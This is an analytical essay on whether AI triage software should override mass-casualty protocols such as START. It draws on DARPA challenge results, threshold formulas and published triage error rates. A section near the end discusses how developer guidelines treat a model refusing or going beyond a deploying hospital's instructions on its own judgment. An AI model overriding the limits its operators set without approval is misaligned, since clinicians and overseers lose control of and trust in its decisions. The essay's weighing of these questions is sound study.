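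Independent judgment can help when the formula leaves out an important fact. The Sacco method would probably send the hoarse man from the fire late, because its score, based on breathing, pulse and movement, would rate his chances of survival as high. A language model can predict from the paramedic's description that those chances will fall sharply if he waits.

Designers should add a rule for hoarseness after a fire, but they can't add one for every fact that might matter. A casualty may mention a blood-thinning drug, or a driver may report over the radio that the bridge to the trauma centre has closed. The system might pass some of these facts to a formula, for instance by lowering the number of ambulance places. Noora Health's model does something similar when it extracts symptoms and leaves the decision to rules. But when the formula has no input for a fact, the system must either ignore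 the fact or depart from the protocol. This argument for departure is narrower than the claim that the AI knows better, and I think it is more convincing.

### Sensors and the DARPA Triage Challenge

A system that departs from START needs information that START leaves out, and DARPA spent three years encouraging teams to collect it through the DARPA Triage Challenge. Jeremy Pamplin, the physician who runs the challenge, called current triage methods "time consuming and fragile" in a DARPA announcement (2025). In one part of the contest, drones and robots looked for casualties and assessed them. In the other, algorithms predicted which patients would need a life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube or a blood transfusion.

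The robots can gather far more information than START uses. In *DARPA Triage Challenge*, Pamplin describes teams that measure heart rate from tiny changes in skin colour and detect breathing with radar or infrared cameras. Some robots talk to casualties through a loudspeaker, and language models analyse the recorded replies. Such a system might in principle notice a hoarse voice.

The robot teams competed in their final in November 2026 at a training site in Texas. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scenario as a tornado that had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some lay in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others wandered around asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million prize with custom-built drones and three four-legged robots.

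Human medics entered the course five minutes after the machines and used the information they sent back. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* assigns 25 percent of the score to finding casualties quickly, 25 percent to classifying them quickly, 20 percent to how many severely injured casualties the medics treated before they "died", and 30 percent to evacuation decisions, half of it for picking the right people for the first vehicles. These last measures are close to Sacco's question of who should go first. But the casualties were actors with scripted injuries, so the win is evidence that robots can help medics find and sort people, but only weak evidence that a machine can tell which real patients would survive a delay.

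Sensors also miss things that a medic would find. In the Tech Briefs video transcript *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a speaker explains that a medic often rolls a casualty over and feels the back for blood, which the robots cannot do. A robot with radar and a heart-rate camera could therefore overrule a paramedic's red tag with less information than the paramedic has about the wound that matters.

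Realistic training data are scarce too. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a battlefield system that combines drone video with chest sensors and correctly recognized 85.7 percent of actions. The videos showed healthy cadets acting out six behaviours, such as limping or collapsing, and the researchers used intensive care patients' records to make some of the cadets' vital signs resemble those of injured people. The figure measures how well the system recognizes acted behaviours, and a human still makes the triage decision.

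The prediction contest used records of real trauma patients. DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) set three tasks for the final and allowed no human input during any of them:

- **First Look:** use early data from before the patient reaches hospital to predict which interventions the patient will receive, and when, up to four hours after admission.
- **Continuous Alert:** take in new hospital data every 30 seconds and predict the interventions of the next 15 minutes.
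- **Resource Allocation:** assign limited medical resources among the casualties of a simulated disaster.

First Look is the kind of forecast the man from the fire needs. Resource Allocation goes further by requiring algorithms to adjust their recommendations to the resources available, as DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care* explains.

Vital signs alone can carry a good deal of information. DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* reports that the top team in the 2025 round, MSAI, scored 25.87 points when its algorithm had detailed health records and 25.53 when it had only vital signs. The small difference is encouraging for use at the scene of a disaster, where nobody has the records.

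### Uncertain estimates

The main objection is that nobody at the scene knows these probabilities. The example with two ambulances works because it supplies them. A real crew sees two injured people, and if an AI system puts one at 0.5 and the other at 0.35, those precise figures may be guesses.

DARPA's own results support this worry. Pamplin reports the nine teams' balanced accuracy in 2025, which is the average of an algorithm's accuracy among patients who needed an intervention and its accuracy among those who did not. Random guessing would score 50 percent on average. When the algorithms had only vital signs, two teams exceeded 80 percent for brain injury treatment, but none did for blood products, airway support, chest decompression, bleeding control or emergency surgery. With detailed records, between one and three teams exceeded 80 percent for each type of intervention.

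Even an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time would make many mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 casualties need a transfusion, and the algorithm correctly classifies 80 percent of those who do and 80 percent of those who don't. It would identify 8 of the 10 who need blood and miss 2, but it would also flag 18 people who don't need it, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

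The algorithms also predicted which patients would receive blood, whereas the Sacco method requires predictions of how patients would fare if they waited. Hospital records show who received blood, but they rarely show what would have happened if those patients had waited two hours, because doctors try to prevent such delays. Two patients may both need a transfusion even though only one would die from the delay.

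Defenders of departure can reply that triage under START involves the same uncertainty, but the protocol doesn't make it explicit. Its cut-off of 30 breaths a minute is also a guess about who can wait. Even if nobody estimates survival, someone must choose who gets the first ambulance, and that choice will favour one patient's chances over another's. The fair test is whether an algorithm's uncertain estimates lead to better choices than START's cut-offs for the same patients. A low score for the algorithm isn't enough to determine this.

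The estimates also only need to put people in the right order. In the first example, the system estimates that A's chance of survival will fall to 0.5 by the time the second ambulance comes. If the other three figures are right, putting A first remains the better choice as long as the true chance is below 0.85, which is 0.35 above the estimate. If A and B would lose almost the same amount by waiting, the system may well get the order wrong, but the mistake causes few extra deaths on average.

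This reply works well against random errors and less well against systematic ones. If a model consistently exaggerates how fast a certain injury gets worse, it will send everyone with that injury ahead of people who need the ambulance more. Picking the largest of fifty estimated gains makes this worse, because the largest is likely to be an overestimate. Researchers can look for such errors in a formula by comparing its predictions with what happened to past patients. They have much less to compare when a language model reasons about an unusual casualty whom no formula covers, which is also the kind of case where departing from the protocol would be most useful.

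## The case for departures within limits

A system can keep the protocol's category as its default and depart from it only under conditions its designers set beforehand. People who favour this approach accept that START gives the hoarse man the wrong tag, but also that a language model's reasoning about an unusual casualty is too hard to check for the model to override tags freely. Their position resembles Schauer's account of judges who set a rule aside only for a very strong reason.

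Limits help only if they block more bad departures than good ones. The invented system corrected 80 of a protocol's 100 errors per 1,000 casualties but made 90 correct tags wrong, leaving 110 errors. If a limit let through three quarters of its good departures and a third of its bad ones, the system would remove 60 errors and add 30, leaving 70, fewer than either the protocol or the unrestricted system. But if the limit blocked half of each kind, 105 errors would remain, and the hospital would do better to follow the protocol.

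### Ways to set the limit

The most cautious design always gives the protocol's tag and flags any disagreement. The man from the fire stays green, with a warning about his airway. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong, 2026) proposes a similar role for a Hong Kong system that draws on guidelines and past cases. It would work alongside triage nurses and flag assignments that look risky or conflict with its own. But a flag is useless if nobody reads it, and if the system is working unattended at a stadium exit, the next crew may see a green tag and check nothing else.

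A bolder design lets the system raise a patient's priority but never lower it, so it could move the man to yellow or red by itself. An ordinary program can enforce this limit by computing START's tag and rejecting anything lower. No patient can then lose priority because the model misjudged them, although they can still lose a bed to someone the model wrongly upgraded. The system also can't correct overtriage, such as START's yellow tag for a wheelchair user with a scratched arm.

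Designers can instead list the reasons that justify a departure, such as a hoarse voice after a fire in an enclosed space. They can draw on existing criteria. ASPR TRACIE recommends that crews in a mass casualty incident also use their everyday criteria for critical trauma patients where relevant. Reviewers can easily check a listed reason, but the list just makes the protocol longer. It still doesn't cover facts that nobody thought to include, like the closed bridge, which were the best argument for using judgment. A broad entry such as "any sign that the patient will soon get worse" covers more cases, but it leaves most of the judgment to the model.

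Another option is to require a clinician's approval before the tag changes. But if the protocol's tag stands until someone answers, the man stays green while the paramedic is busy with someone else. A system could instead apply upgrades immediately and let a clinician reverse them, but hold downgrades until someone approves them, much as SALT does with the grey tag.

Finally, designers can cap departures, say at five per hundred casualties. If many hospitals share a faulty model, the cap limits each one to a few wrong upgrades. But a system that makes its departures in order of arrival may use them all on doubtful cases before a clear one appears. And if forty hoarse people come out of the same building, thirty-five keep the tags that START gave them. Reaching the cap so quickly would suggest that either the model or the protocol is failing badly in this incident, so the system should then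 call a supervisor.

Designers can combine these limits. A system might raise a patient's priority on its own for listed reasons, ask a clinician about raising it for other reasons, and never lower it without approval.

### How sure the system must be

All of these designs leave open how much confidence should be enough to justify a departure. Let *p* be the probability that the departure is right, *G* the gain if it is right, and *L* the loss if it is wrong, both compared with following the protocol. The expected benefit of departing is

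*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when *p*(*G* + *L*) is greater than *L*, so the system should depart only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Medicine already has this formula in Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. As *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes it, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two formulas are the same, with *B* in place of *G* and *H* in place of *L*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of doctors who may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but who want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

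Undertriage is usually the more harmful error because it can delay care until the patient can no longer be saved, as *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* explains. Suppose a correct upgrade raises total expected survivors by 0.30 and a wrong one lowers them by 0.03. The system then needs to be only about 9 percent confident that an upgrade is correct to justify making it. For a downgrade, the gain and loss are swapped, so the threshold is about 91 percent.

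These invented figures assume that beds are fairly easy to find. When beds are scarce, a wrong upgrade may take one from another patient, which brings the total loss to 0.15. A correct downgrade then gains 0.15 because it may leave a bed for someone else.

| Departure | *G* | *L* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, beds available | 0.30 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Upward, beds scarce | 0.30 | 0.15 | 33% |
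| Downward, beds available | 0.03 | 0.30 | 91% |
| Downward, beds scarce | 0.15 | 0.30 | 67% |

When resources are scarce, raising a patient's priority is harder to justify and lowering it is easier. The rule that a system may raise priority but not lower it therefore makes the most sense on an ordinary night in an emergency department, and the least in the kind of disaster START and SALT were designed for.

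Even a threshold of 33 percent may be too low. An upgraded patient takes another patient's bed whether or not the upgrade was right, so scarcity should reduce the gain from a correct upgrade as well as increase the loss from a wrong one. If losing the bed harms the other patient by 0.12, *G* falls to 0.18, *L* rises to 0.15, and the threshold becomes 45 percent.

A designer can also set the wrong threshold by counting the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of this in medicine, where an analyst may use the chance of a bad outcome both to define the disease and to value the treatment. In triage, *G* has to be the gain for a patient whose airway is closing. Suppose one in five hoarse survivors has a closing airway and would gain 0.30 from an upgrade. The average gain across all hoarse survivors is then 0.06, and a designer who uses that average as *G* gets a threshold of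 33 percent. The system leaves them all green because their 20 percent chance of a closing airway is below the threshold. With the correct *G* of 0.30, the threshold is 9 percent, and upgrading them is worthwhile as long as beds are available.

The formula also treats a death caused by overriding the protocol as no worse than one caused by following it. An ambulance service may disagree, for instance because it thinks the public would be less forgiving of a death caused by an override. Djulbegovic and colleagues handle such preferences by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight. If the service gives the loss from a wrong departure a weight of three, the threshold for an upgrade rises from 9 to 23 percent.

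Doctors seldom use the threshold model, partly because its results often look implausible beside the thresholds they act on. That is a reason to doubt any particular threshold it produces. But if a software designer leaves the threshold out, the system will still depart from protocol at some level of confidence that nobody chose.

The system's stated confidence must also match how often it is right. Suppose a model reports 95 percent confidence in its downgrades but is right only 80 percent of the time. Each downgrade passes the 91 percent threshold, yet loses 0.036 expected survivors on average. Equal overconfidence would do less damage with upgrades because their threshold is low. If the model reports 35 percent confidence and is right 20 percent of the time, its upgrades still gain 0.036 expected survivors on average when beds are available.

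### When upgrades add up

A system that can only raise priorities will tend to overtriage, and generative AI already seems to do so. In *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies, Hong, Crowder and colleagues report that generative AI has an overtriage bias that could strain resources.

The threshold can make this worse if designers apply it to one patient at a time. Suppose that 30 green-tagged casualties each have a 10 percent chance of a hidden serious injury. Each passes the 9 percent threshold, so each upgrade looks justified on its own. If the system upgrades all 30, about 3 upgrades are right and 27 are wrong. While beds are available, this gains only 0.09 expected survivors. But 30 extra patients may well fill the beds. If each wrong upgrade then loses 0.15 expected survivors, the same decisions lead to a net loss of more than three expected survivors.

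Researchers disagree about how much overtriage matters. Lerner and colleagues cite evidence from earlier disasters that mortality rises almost linearly with overtriage. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, by Hupert and colleagues, tested this relationship with a computer simulation of hospitals treating casualties whose chances of survival fell as they waited. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *Triage Study Challenges Notions of Emergency Medical Response to Disaster*, they found that the relationship is not linear and depends heavily on whether hospitals have spare trauma bays. When capacity is plentiful, overtriage can save lives by getting more people into emergency care.

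A published reply, *Is overtriage associated with increased mortality? The evidence says yes*, objects that the simulation doesn't match trauma systems' experience in real incidents. The objection is fair, although counts from a handful of past disasters can't easily separate the effect of overtriage from the effects of everything else that went wrong. The disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem, because the simulation also indicated that overtriage may be harmful when capacity is short.

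The best reply to the objection is to recalculate *L* as beds fill. The system might upgrade patients at 9 percent early in the incident and require 33 percent or more by the end. This requires a live count of free beds, which crews may not have. A cap on upgrades is cruder but works without one.

The system could also ask for something that takes fewer resources than a red tag, such as an early look at the hoarse man's airway. If an unnecessary look does 0.005 of harm to other patients and a needed one gains 0.25, the threshold for asking is only a 2 percent chance that the look is needed. Flagging is attractive for the same reason, provided that somebody has time to respond.

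### Asking a clinician

If a medic has to answer confirmation requests for 20 of every 100 casualties, and each answer takes 15 seconds, the medic spends five minutes answering them, which is long enough to triage ten more people with START.

The threshold argument extends to the decision whether to ask. Suppose that a clinician's check costs other patients *c* in expected survivors and always reveals the right category. If the system would otherwise follow the protocol, a check is worthwhile when *pG* > *c*, because it may uncover a departure that should be made. If the system would otherwise depart, a check is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, because it may prevent a mistake. So the system should ask only when

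*c*/*G* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

With *c* at 0.01 and beds available, the system should ask a clinician about an upgrade when its confidence is between 3 and 67 percent. Below 3 percent it should follow the protocol, and above 67 percent it should upgrade without asking. For a downgrade, it should ask between 33 and 97 percent, so almost every downgrade it would seriously consider needs a clinician's check. If *c* is above about 0.027, no level of confidence justifies asking in either case. Real clinicians make mistakes, which reduces the value of a check and narrows these ranges.

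Clinicians may also approve whatever the system proposes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that frequent requests to approve trivial actions could lead users to confirm everything automatically. This is a designer's warning about software assistants in general, not a finding about paramedics, but a tired crew with dozens of casualties seems at least as likely to develop the habit.

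Designers can reduce the risk by having the system ask few questions and ask them about the patient. A paramedic can answer "Approve red?" without looking up, but has to listen to the patient to answer "Is his voice hoarse?" Designers could also have the clinician choose a category before seeing the system's, though this takes longer. The explanation is harder to word well. Hong and colleagues report that clinicians find technical visualizations burdensome and prefer plain-language summaries that follow clinical guidelines. Such summaries are quicker to check, but clinicians may also accept a wrong proposal more easily when its summary is fluent.

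None of these measures will keep every clinician attentive, so it matters what happens under each design when attention lapses. Patients get the protocol's tags if clinicians ignore flags, but they get the model's tags if clinicians approve every proposal, and the hospital has then adopted free departure without intending to. A hospital that distrusts the model more than the protocol should therefore prefer flags. One that thinks the protocol is the bigger danger may accept the risk that clinicians will approve proposals without checking them for upgrades, but it has little reason to do so for downgrades.

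### What developers tell general-purpose models

A hospital that builds triage software on a general-purpose language model also gets the model's trained habits about when to follow instructions. Two of the largest developers have published what they want those habits to be.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an experienced professional trusted to work without a rigid checklist. It also raises the concern that training a model to follow a rule where it doesn't help could teach it a broader, worse habit, such as caring more about avoiding blame than about the person it is dealing with. This might happen to a model trained to follow a triage protocol even when that means giving green tags to people with burned airways.

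By one account, clear rules make most sense when errors are so harmful that predictability becomes critical, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Triage plainly meets the first condition. It may also meet the third, since patients who learn which words get them a red tag have an incentive to use them. Patients can manipulate a fixed protocol too. START gives a green tag to those who can walk, so a patient could avoid one by refusing to walk.

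Under the constitution, Claude should also generally follow the instructions of a business that deploys it even without stated reasons, as a new employee would, but give the business less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. It may voice concerns and still do the task as asked. A hospital's instruction to use START has an obvious legitimate purpose, so Claude would most likely give the hoarse man a green tag with a warning. But it could also conclude that a green tag would contribute to serious harm, and the constitution allows it to refuse an instruction on that ground.

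OpenAI sets stricter limits. Its models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and they may politely push back. But they must stay within an agreed scope of action, even when going beyond it seems best for the user. If a broader scope would give much better results, the model should say so and ask for approval. Under this guidance, a model told to assign START's categories should tag the man green and raise the alarm, while one told only to triage the casualties has more freedom. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec, and none of the changes they name affects these rules.

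In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants models to follow this chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case, because otherwise the company would be deciding which instructions are good for society. It adds that explicit policies help because a model has only the current interaction to work from and rarely has information about safeguards elsewhere. A triage system has the same difficulty when it has no information about whether a medic is already on the way to re-examine the green-tagged group.

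Both companies say that their models don't always behave as the documents intend, and Anthropic adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. A hospital therefore needs to write its own conditions for departure and, where possible, enforce them outside the model. Ordinary code can block downgrades, cap the number of departures, and hold a tag until a clinician approves the change. It can't verify whether the man's voice is hoarse, or whether a model that reports 95 percent confidence is right 95 percent of the time.

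## How often protocols sort patients wrongly

Departing from the protocol can only help a patient whom the protocol has mis-sorted. The invented system that corrected 80 percent of a protocol's errors and wrongly changed 10 percent of its correct tags does good overall if the protocol mis-sorts more than about 111 casualties in every 1,000, and harm if it mis-sorts fewer. Published error rates for START alone range from 1 percent to 73 percent, largely because the studies measured different things.

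### START in exercises

*METASTART* (2021), a meta-analysis of 32 studies, puts START's overall accuracy at 73 percent, with 14 percent overtriage and 10 percent undertriage. Accuracy in individual studies ranged from 27 to 99 percent. The researchers concluded that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster triage tool and called for a better method, though they thought START might be about as accurate as existing alternatives.

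The 73 percent mostly measures how well people apply START. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022) reviews what appear to be the same 32 studies. In all but two, researchers compared participants' tags with an answer key. The participants ranged from paramedics to college students, and the casualties were often actors or descriptions on paper. Training made a large difference. In one Italian trial, first responders with no medical background tagged 94 percent of paper cases correctly after a last-minute lesson on START, compared with 60 percent without it.

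Twenty-two of the 32 studies did not report how they determined the correct tags. Some may have used the tags START prescribes and others experts' opinions, so the average mixes errors in applying START with errors in its design, in unknown proportions, and can't show how often START itself fails.

### START in hospital records

Trauma registries, databases of injured patients treated in hospital, allow a more direct test. Researchers use a patient's recorded vital signs to work out START's tag, then check whether the patient later received a life-saving intervention. Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues (2022) reviewed twelve studies of this general kind in *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents*. Among 127,233 patients from a British civilian registry, Vassallo and colleagues found that START gave a red tag to only 28.8 percent of those who needed a life-saving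 intervention (its sensitivity). It correctly kept 94.3 percent of the other patients out of red (its specificity).

A protocol can miss seven in ten of the patients who most need help and still look accurate overall. Marcussen and colleagues added up START's results from eight studies, with most of the patients coming from the British registry:

| | Needed a life-saving intervention | Did not need one |
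|---|---|---|
| START tag red | 8,411 | 6,054 |
| Any other tag | 19,065 | 99,565 |

START sorted 81 percent of these patients correctly, but a responder who never used a red tag would have sorted 79 percent correctly, because only a fifth needed an intervention. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a protocol identifies patients in danger.

The table also shows why published overtriage rates are hard to compare. *METASTART* counts overtriage as a share of all casualties, which here would be 6,054 out of 133,095, or 4.5 percent. Many trauma researchers count it as a share of the patients tagged urgent, which would be 6,054 out of 14,465, or 42 percent. *Effectiveness of and Adherence to Triage Algorithms During Prehospital Response* (Kamler, Taube and colleagues, 2023) uses the second definition and gives START an overtriage rate of 45 percent in the British registry.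 Because the denominators differ, that rate can't be compared directly with the 14 percent in *METASTART*, though it is about three times as high. The denominator matters for undertriage too, since START's misses are 14 percent of all the patients in the table and 69 percent of those who needed an intervention.

A surgeon preparing for arrivals needs to know what share of the red tags are false, and a patient with internal bleeding would care about the 69 percent.

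Even the sensitivity figure depends on the researchers' choices. Malik and colleagues used the same British registry over an overlapping period and found that START identified 53.7 percent of critically injured patients aged 16 to 64 and 45.9 percent of older ones. START had not changed, so the difference from the 28.8 percent figure presumably comes from which patients the researchers included and how they defined a critical injury. Across the studies in the review, the window in which an intervention had to happen ranged from one to twelve hours.

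Marcussen and colleagues judged every study to be at risk of bias. Some studies excluded almost half of the eligible patients because their records were incomplete. The reference standard is also imperfect, because whether a patient receives an intervention depends partly on the doctor and on how busy the hospital is.

All but one of the studies in the review assumed that no patient could walk. In a real incident, START would give a green tag to a walking patient with internal bleeding, and nobody would take the vital signs that might have revealed it. Because the studies skip the walking check, they probably overstate START's sensitivity. The review also left out studies of burn casualties, so it can't show how often START fails people like the man who walked out of the smoke.

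### Rival protocols and SALT

Other short protocols have similar problems. In studies that tested both, START identified 57.8 percent of critically injured patients and the widely used Triage Sieve identified 34.8 percent. CareFlight, an Australian protocol, did slightly better than START on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, but no protocol was best on every measure.

Protocols that find more critical patients usually raise more false alarms. In Vassallo's data, the Modified Physiological Triage Tool (MPTT) found 57.6 percent of critical patients, twice as many as START, but its specificity was only 71.5 percent. Suppose 200 of 1,000 casualties need a life-saving intervention. At these rates, START would correctly tag 58 of them red and wrongly tag about 46 others, while the MPTT would correctly tag 115 and wrongly tag 228. The MPTT is the better choice if hospitals have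 room for all 343 of its red patients, but it may be worse if they have room for only 100.

Adding information to START doesn't necessarily help much. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a guideline review, describes a test on 530,695 trauma patients in which researchers changed START's green tags to yellow for everyone over 75. The change raised the tags' score for predicting death from 0.846 to 0.858, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

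Researchers have tested SALT far less than START. The registry review includes only one test of SALT, on 100 patients. SALT gave a red tag to 6 of the 29 who were critically injured, and START gave one to 4. SALT did better in a study of 125 adults in an emergency department, which Kamler and colleagues summarize. It put 52 percent of patients in the right category, undertriaged 26 percent and overtriaged 22 percent. START put 36 percent in the right category, undertriaged 57 percent and overtriaged 7 percent. In a similar study of 115 children, SALT put 59 percent in the right category.

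These results suggest that SALT misses fewer people than START but still sorts many patients wrongly. The samples were small, and SALT's results also depend on who uses it.

Kman and colleagues tested 210 ambulance clinicians and 72 medical trainees in a virtual-reality bombing. Participants matched an expert panel's SALT category for about three quarters of casualties, and the clinicians were moderately more accurate than the trainees. The researchers classed 3.5 percent of all decisions as critical errors, likely to cause death or permanent harm. These mostly happened when a participant wrongly tagged someone as dead or expectant. Many participants also failed to recognize the one casualty who should have been tagged expectant. Only about a third of participants had received any SALT training before the study, so experienced crews might do better.

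Exercises haven't settled which protocol is best. *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (2023), a companion to the registry review, covers fifteen studies with actors, nine of which tested START and three SALT. The reviewers had planned to compare accuracy but found the studies too different to combine. In seven of the studies, the people running the study had themselves decided the correct triage category for each patient.

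### What a faithful machine would fix

Ordinary code applies START without error when its inputs are right, whereas a language model can misapply it, as tests on written cases show. But even perfect application reproduces every error in the protocol's design, so the value of perfect fidelity depends on what share of errors come from application rather than design. A few studies isolate one kind or the other.

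Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, measured how often responders deviate from START. They analysed 1,090 simulated casualties from full-scale exercises in which actors wore cards listing their vital signs. They counted the tag that START gives for those signs as correct. Responders gave that tag to 83.6 percent of casualties, a higher tag to 12.6 percent and a lower one to 3.7 percent.

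Clinicians made these errors even though the answers to START's questions were printed on a card. Carenzo and colleagues suspect that they were also using other medical information. Casualties who were tagged too high tended to have faster heart rates, which START doesn't check, and worse head or chest injuries. Some of the 16.4 percent may therefore be deliberate departures from the protocol, but the study can't separate these from slips.

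Heller, Neidel and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of secondary triage algorithms for mass casualty incidents*, tested seven protocols without a human user by programming them into a spreadsheet and running them on 210 written cases from German hospital drills. Thirty-six emergency physicians had sorted the same cases by clinical experience, with instructions not to use a protocol. If the physicians' median answer was correct, any disagreement with it was therefore an error in the protocol's design.

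A German modification of START correctly tagged 92 percent of the red patients, 72 percent of the green and only 13 percent of the yellow. These figures imply that it agreed with the physicians on about 64 percent of cases. It tagged 62 percent of the yellow patients green, most of them at the protocol's first step, the walking check. This was its most common mistake with yellow patients, and it would make the same one with the hoarse man.

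If design errors really affect 36 percent of casualties, an AI system would have many chances to improve triage by departing from the protocol. The hypothetical system from the start of this section would reduce the errors to about 14 percent. But the physicians' case descriptions could include X-rays and scans, which crews don't have at the scene, so even an excellent AI system would have missed some of what the physicians caught. The researchers had also dropped cases on which an earlier panel couldn't agree, and nobody knows whether real patients sorted the physicians' way would have lived longer.

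Adding Carenzo's 16 percent to Heller's 36 percent would not show that START fails half of all casualties, because the two studies used different cases and slightly different protocols. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. A paramedic who tags the hoarse man red has made an error by Carenzo's answer key, but may have saved his life. A machine that follows START perfectly would remove such good guesses along with the careless mistakes, so it might serve patients no better than the crew it replaced.

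### The Emergency Severity Index

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They compared the level the nurse assigned with the care the patient later received, and estimated that nurses had mis-sorted 32.2 percent of visits. Overtriage made up 28.9 percent of all visits and undertriage 3.3 percent.

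The undertriage rate is low partly because few visitors are critically ill. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9 percent of patients who needed a critical intervention. They placed some stroke patients who urgently needed clot-dissolving drugs at level 4.

The overtriage rate is high partly because triage decisions were judged in hindsight. Sax and colleagues counted a level 2 or 3 patient as overtriaged if the patient used fewer than two types of resource. Suppose a nurse puts the hoarse man at level 2, and a doctor examines his throat, finds it healthy and sends him home. Sax and colleagues would count this as overtriage, although the nurse was right to be cautious. Only about a quarter of the overtriaged visits involved level 2 or 3 patients who used no resources, which the researchers considered meaningful overtriage. We should not expect an AI system to eliminate the rest, because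 some patients have to be examined before a serious problem can be ruled out.

Application and design errors are harder to separate under ESI than under START, because the nurse's judgment is part of the protocol. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals that used ESI, which suggests that they depend heavily on who applies the scale, though the hospitals' patients also differed. A stroke patient placed at level 4 looks like an application error, since nurses using ESI are supposed to give high-risk patients level 2. Concentrated sugar solution was the drug that most often led to level 3 patients being counted as undertriaged, and over half of the patients who received it took diabetes medication that can cause low blood sugar. That looks more like a design error, and the researchers suggest adding an automatic flag for such medication.

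A later study by Sax, Warton and colleagues, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (2025), examined whether undertriage delayed treatment. Of 5,929 patients with a heart attack, a torn aorta or bleeding around the brain, they estimated that nurses had undertriaged 36.7 percent. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited about 9 minutes longer for a doctor to order a scan and spent 64 minutes longer in the department. Those with bleeding around the brain waited 33 minutes longer for blood pressure drugs to be ordered.

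Undertriaged heart attack patients had almost no delay in getting an electrocardiogram, the heart tracing that identifies the attack. All 21 departments had a separate rule that triage nurses should arrange one quickly. A simple extra check can protect patients even when their triage level is wrong, which supports examining the hoarse man's airway early, whatever his triage colour.

The same research group has estimated that nurses mis-sort children more often, in two of every three visits. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also cites an international study in which accuracy was roughly 44 to 50 percent in some settings. The Californian figures come from the fourth version of ESI, and the fifth, released in 2023, gives nurses more detailed guidance on levels 1 and 2.

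### Evidence from real disasters

No randomized trial has compared triage protocols in a real mass casualty incident, for ethical and practical reasons. Researchers have instead done a handful of studies afterwards, using records of these incidents.

After a train crash in California, Kahn and colleagues compared the tags paramedics had assigned with the patients' outcomes. Overall accuracy was 45 percent, and overtriage was substantial. Every critically injured patient had a red tag, but the confidence interval for that result runs from 16 to 100 percent, as one would expect if there were only two such patients. Wisnesky and colleagues note that the study could not show whether the START protocol had failed or the paramedics had misapplied it.

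Challen and Walter applied the START protocol to the records of people injured in the 2005 London bombings. Two reviews give different results for that study. Wisnesky and colleagues report that START identified 50 percent of the critically injured, while Marcussen and colleagues report 100 percent. Marcussen and colleagues' counts for another protocol in the study include only four critically injured people, so one patient would change the result by 25 percentage points.

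A third test used a Taiwanese hospital's records of 105 earthquake victims. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* reports that START had a sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 55 percent for predicting who would go home. Only four victims died, too few to show whether START would have identified the people in most danger.

Kamler and colleagues also collected estimates from eight attacks and accidents between 1983 and 2009. Overtriage ranged from 37 percent after the Oklahoma City bombing to 89 percent after the Madrid train bombings. These figures are probably shares of the patients given urgent priority. Undertriage estimates exist for only four of the eight events and range from 0 to 11 percent. Responders used START in Oklahoma City and in New York in 2001, but neither event has an undertriage estimate.

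Even these figures are weak evidence about the protocols, because responders often don't use them. After a 2009 disaster in Amsterdam, only 12 percent of casualties had a Triage Sieve tag. Kamler and colleagues cite survey results in which 69 percent of responders reported full triage in drills and 16 percent in real incidents. Responders' own judgment may therefore have caused most of the recorded mis-sorting in these disasters.

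## Whether clinicians' departures help patients

A protocol that mis-sorts a third of patients can still be worth following if clinicians who depart from it mostly change correct tags. Psychologists have compared rules with human judgment since the 1950s, and the rules have usually performed better. Fewer researchers have made the comparison in triage, and their results are more favorable to clinicians.

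### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with those made by applying a fixed formula to the same facts. He found about 20 studies that tried both methods, on questions such as whether a paroled prisoner would stay out of jail. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them.

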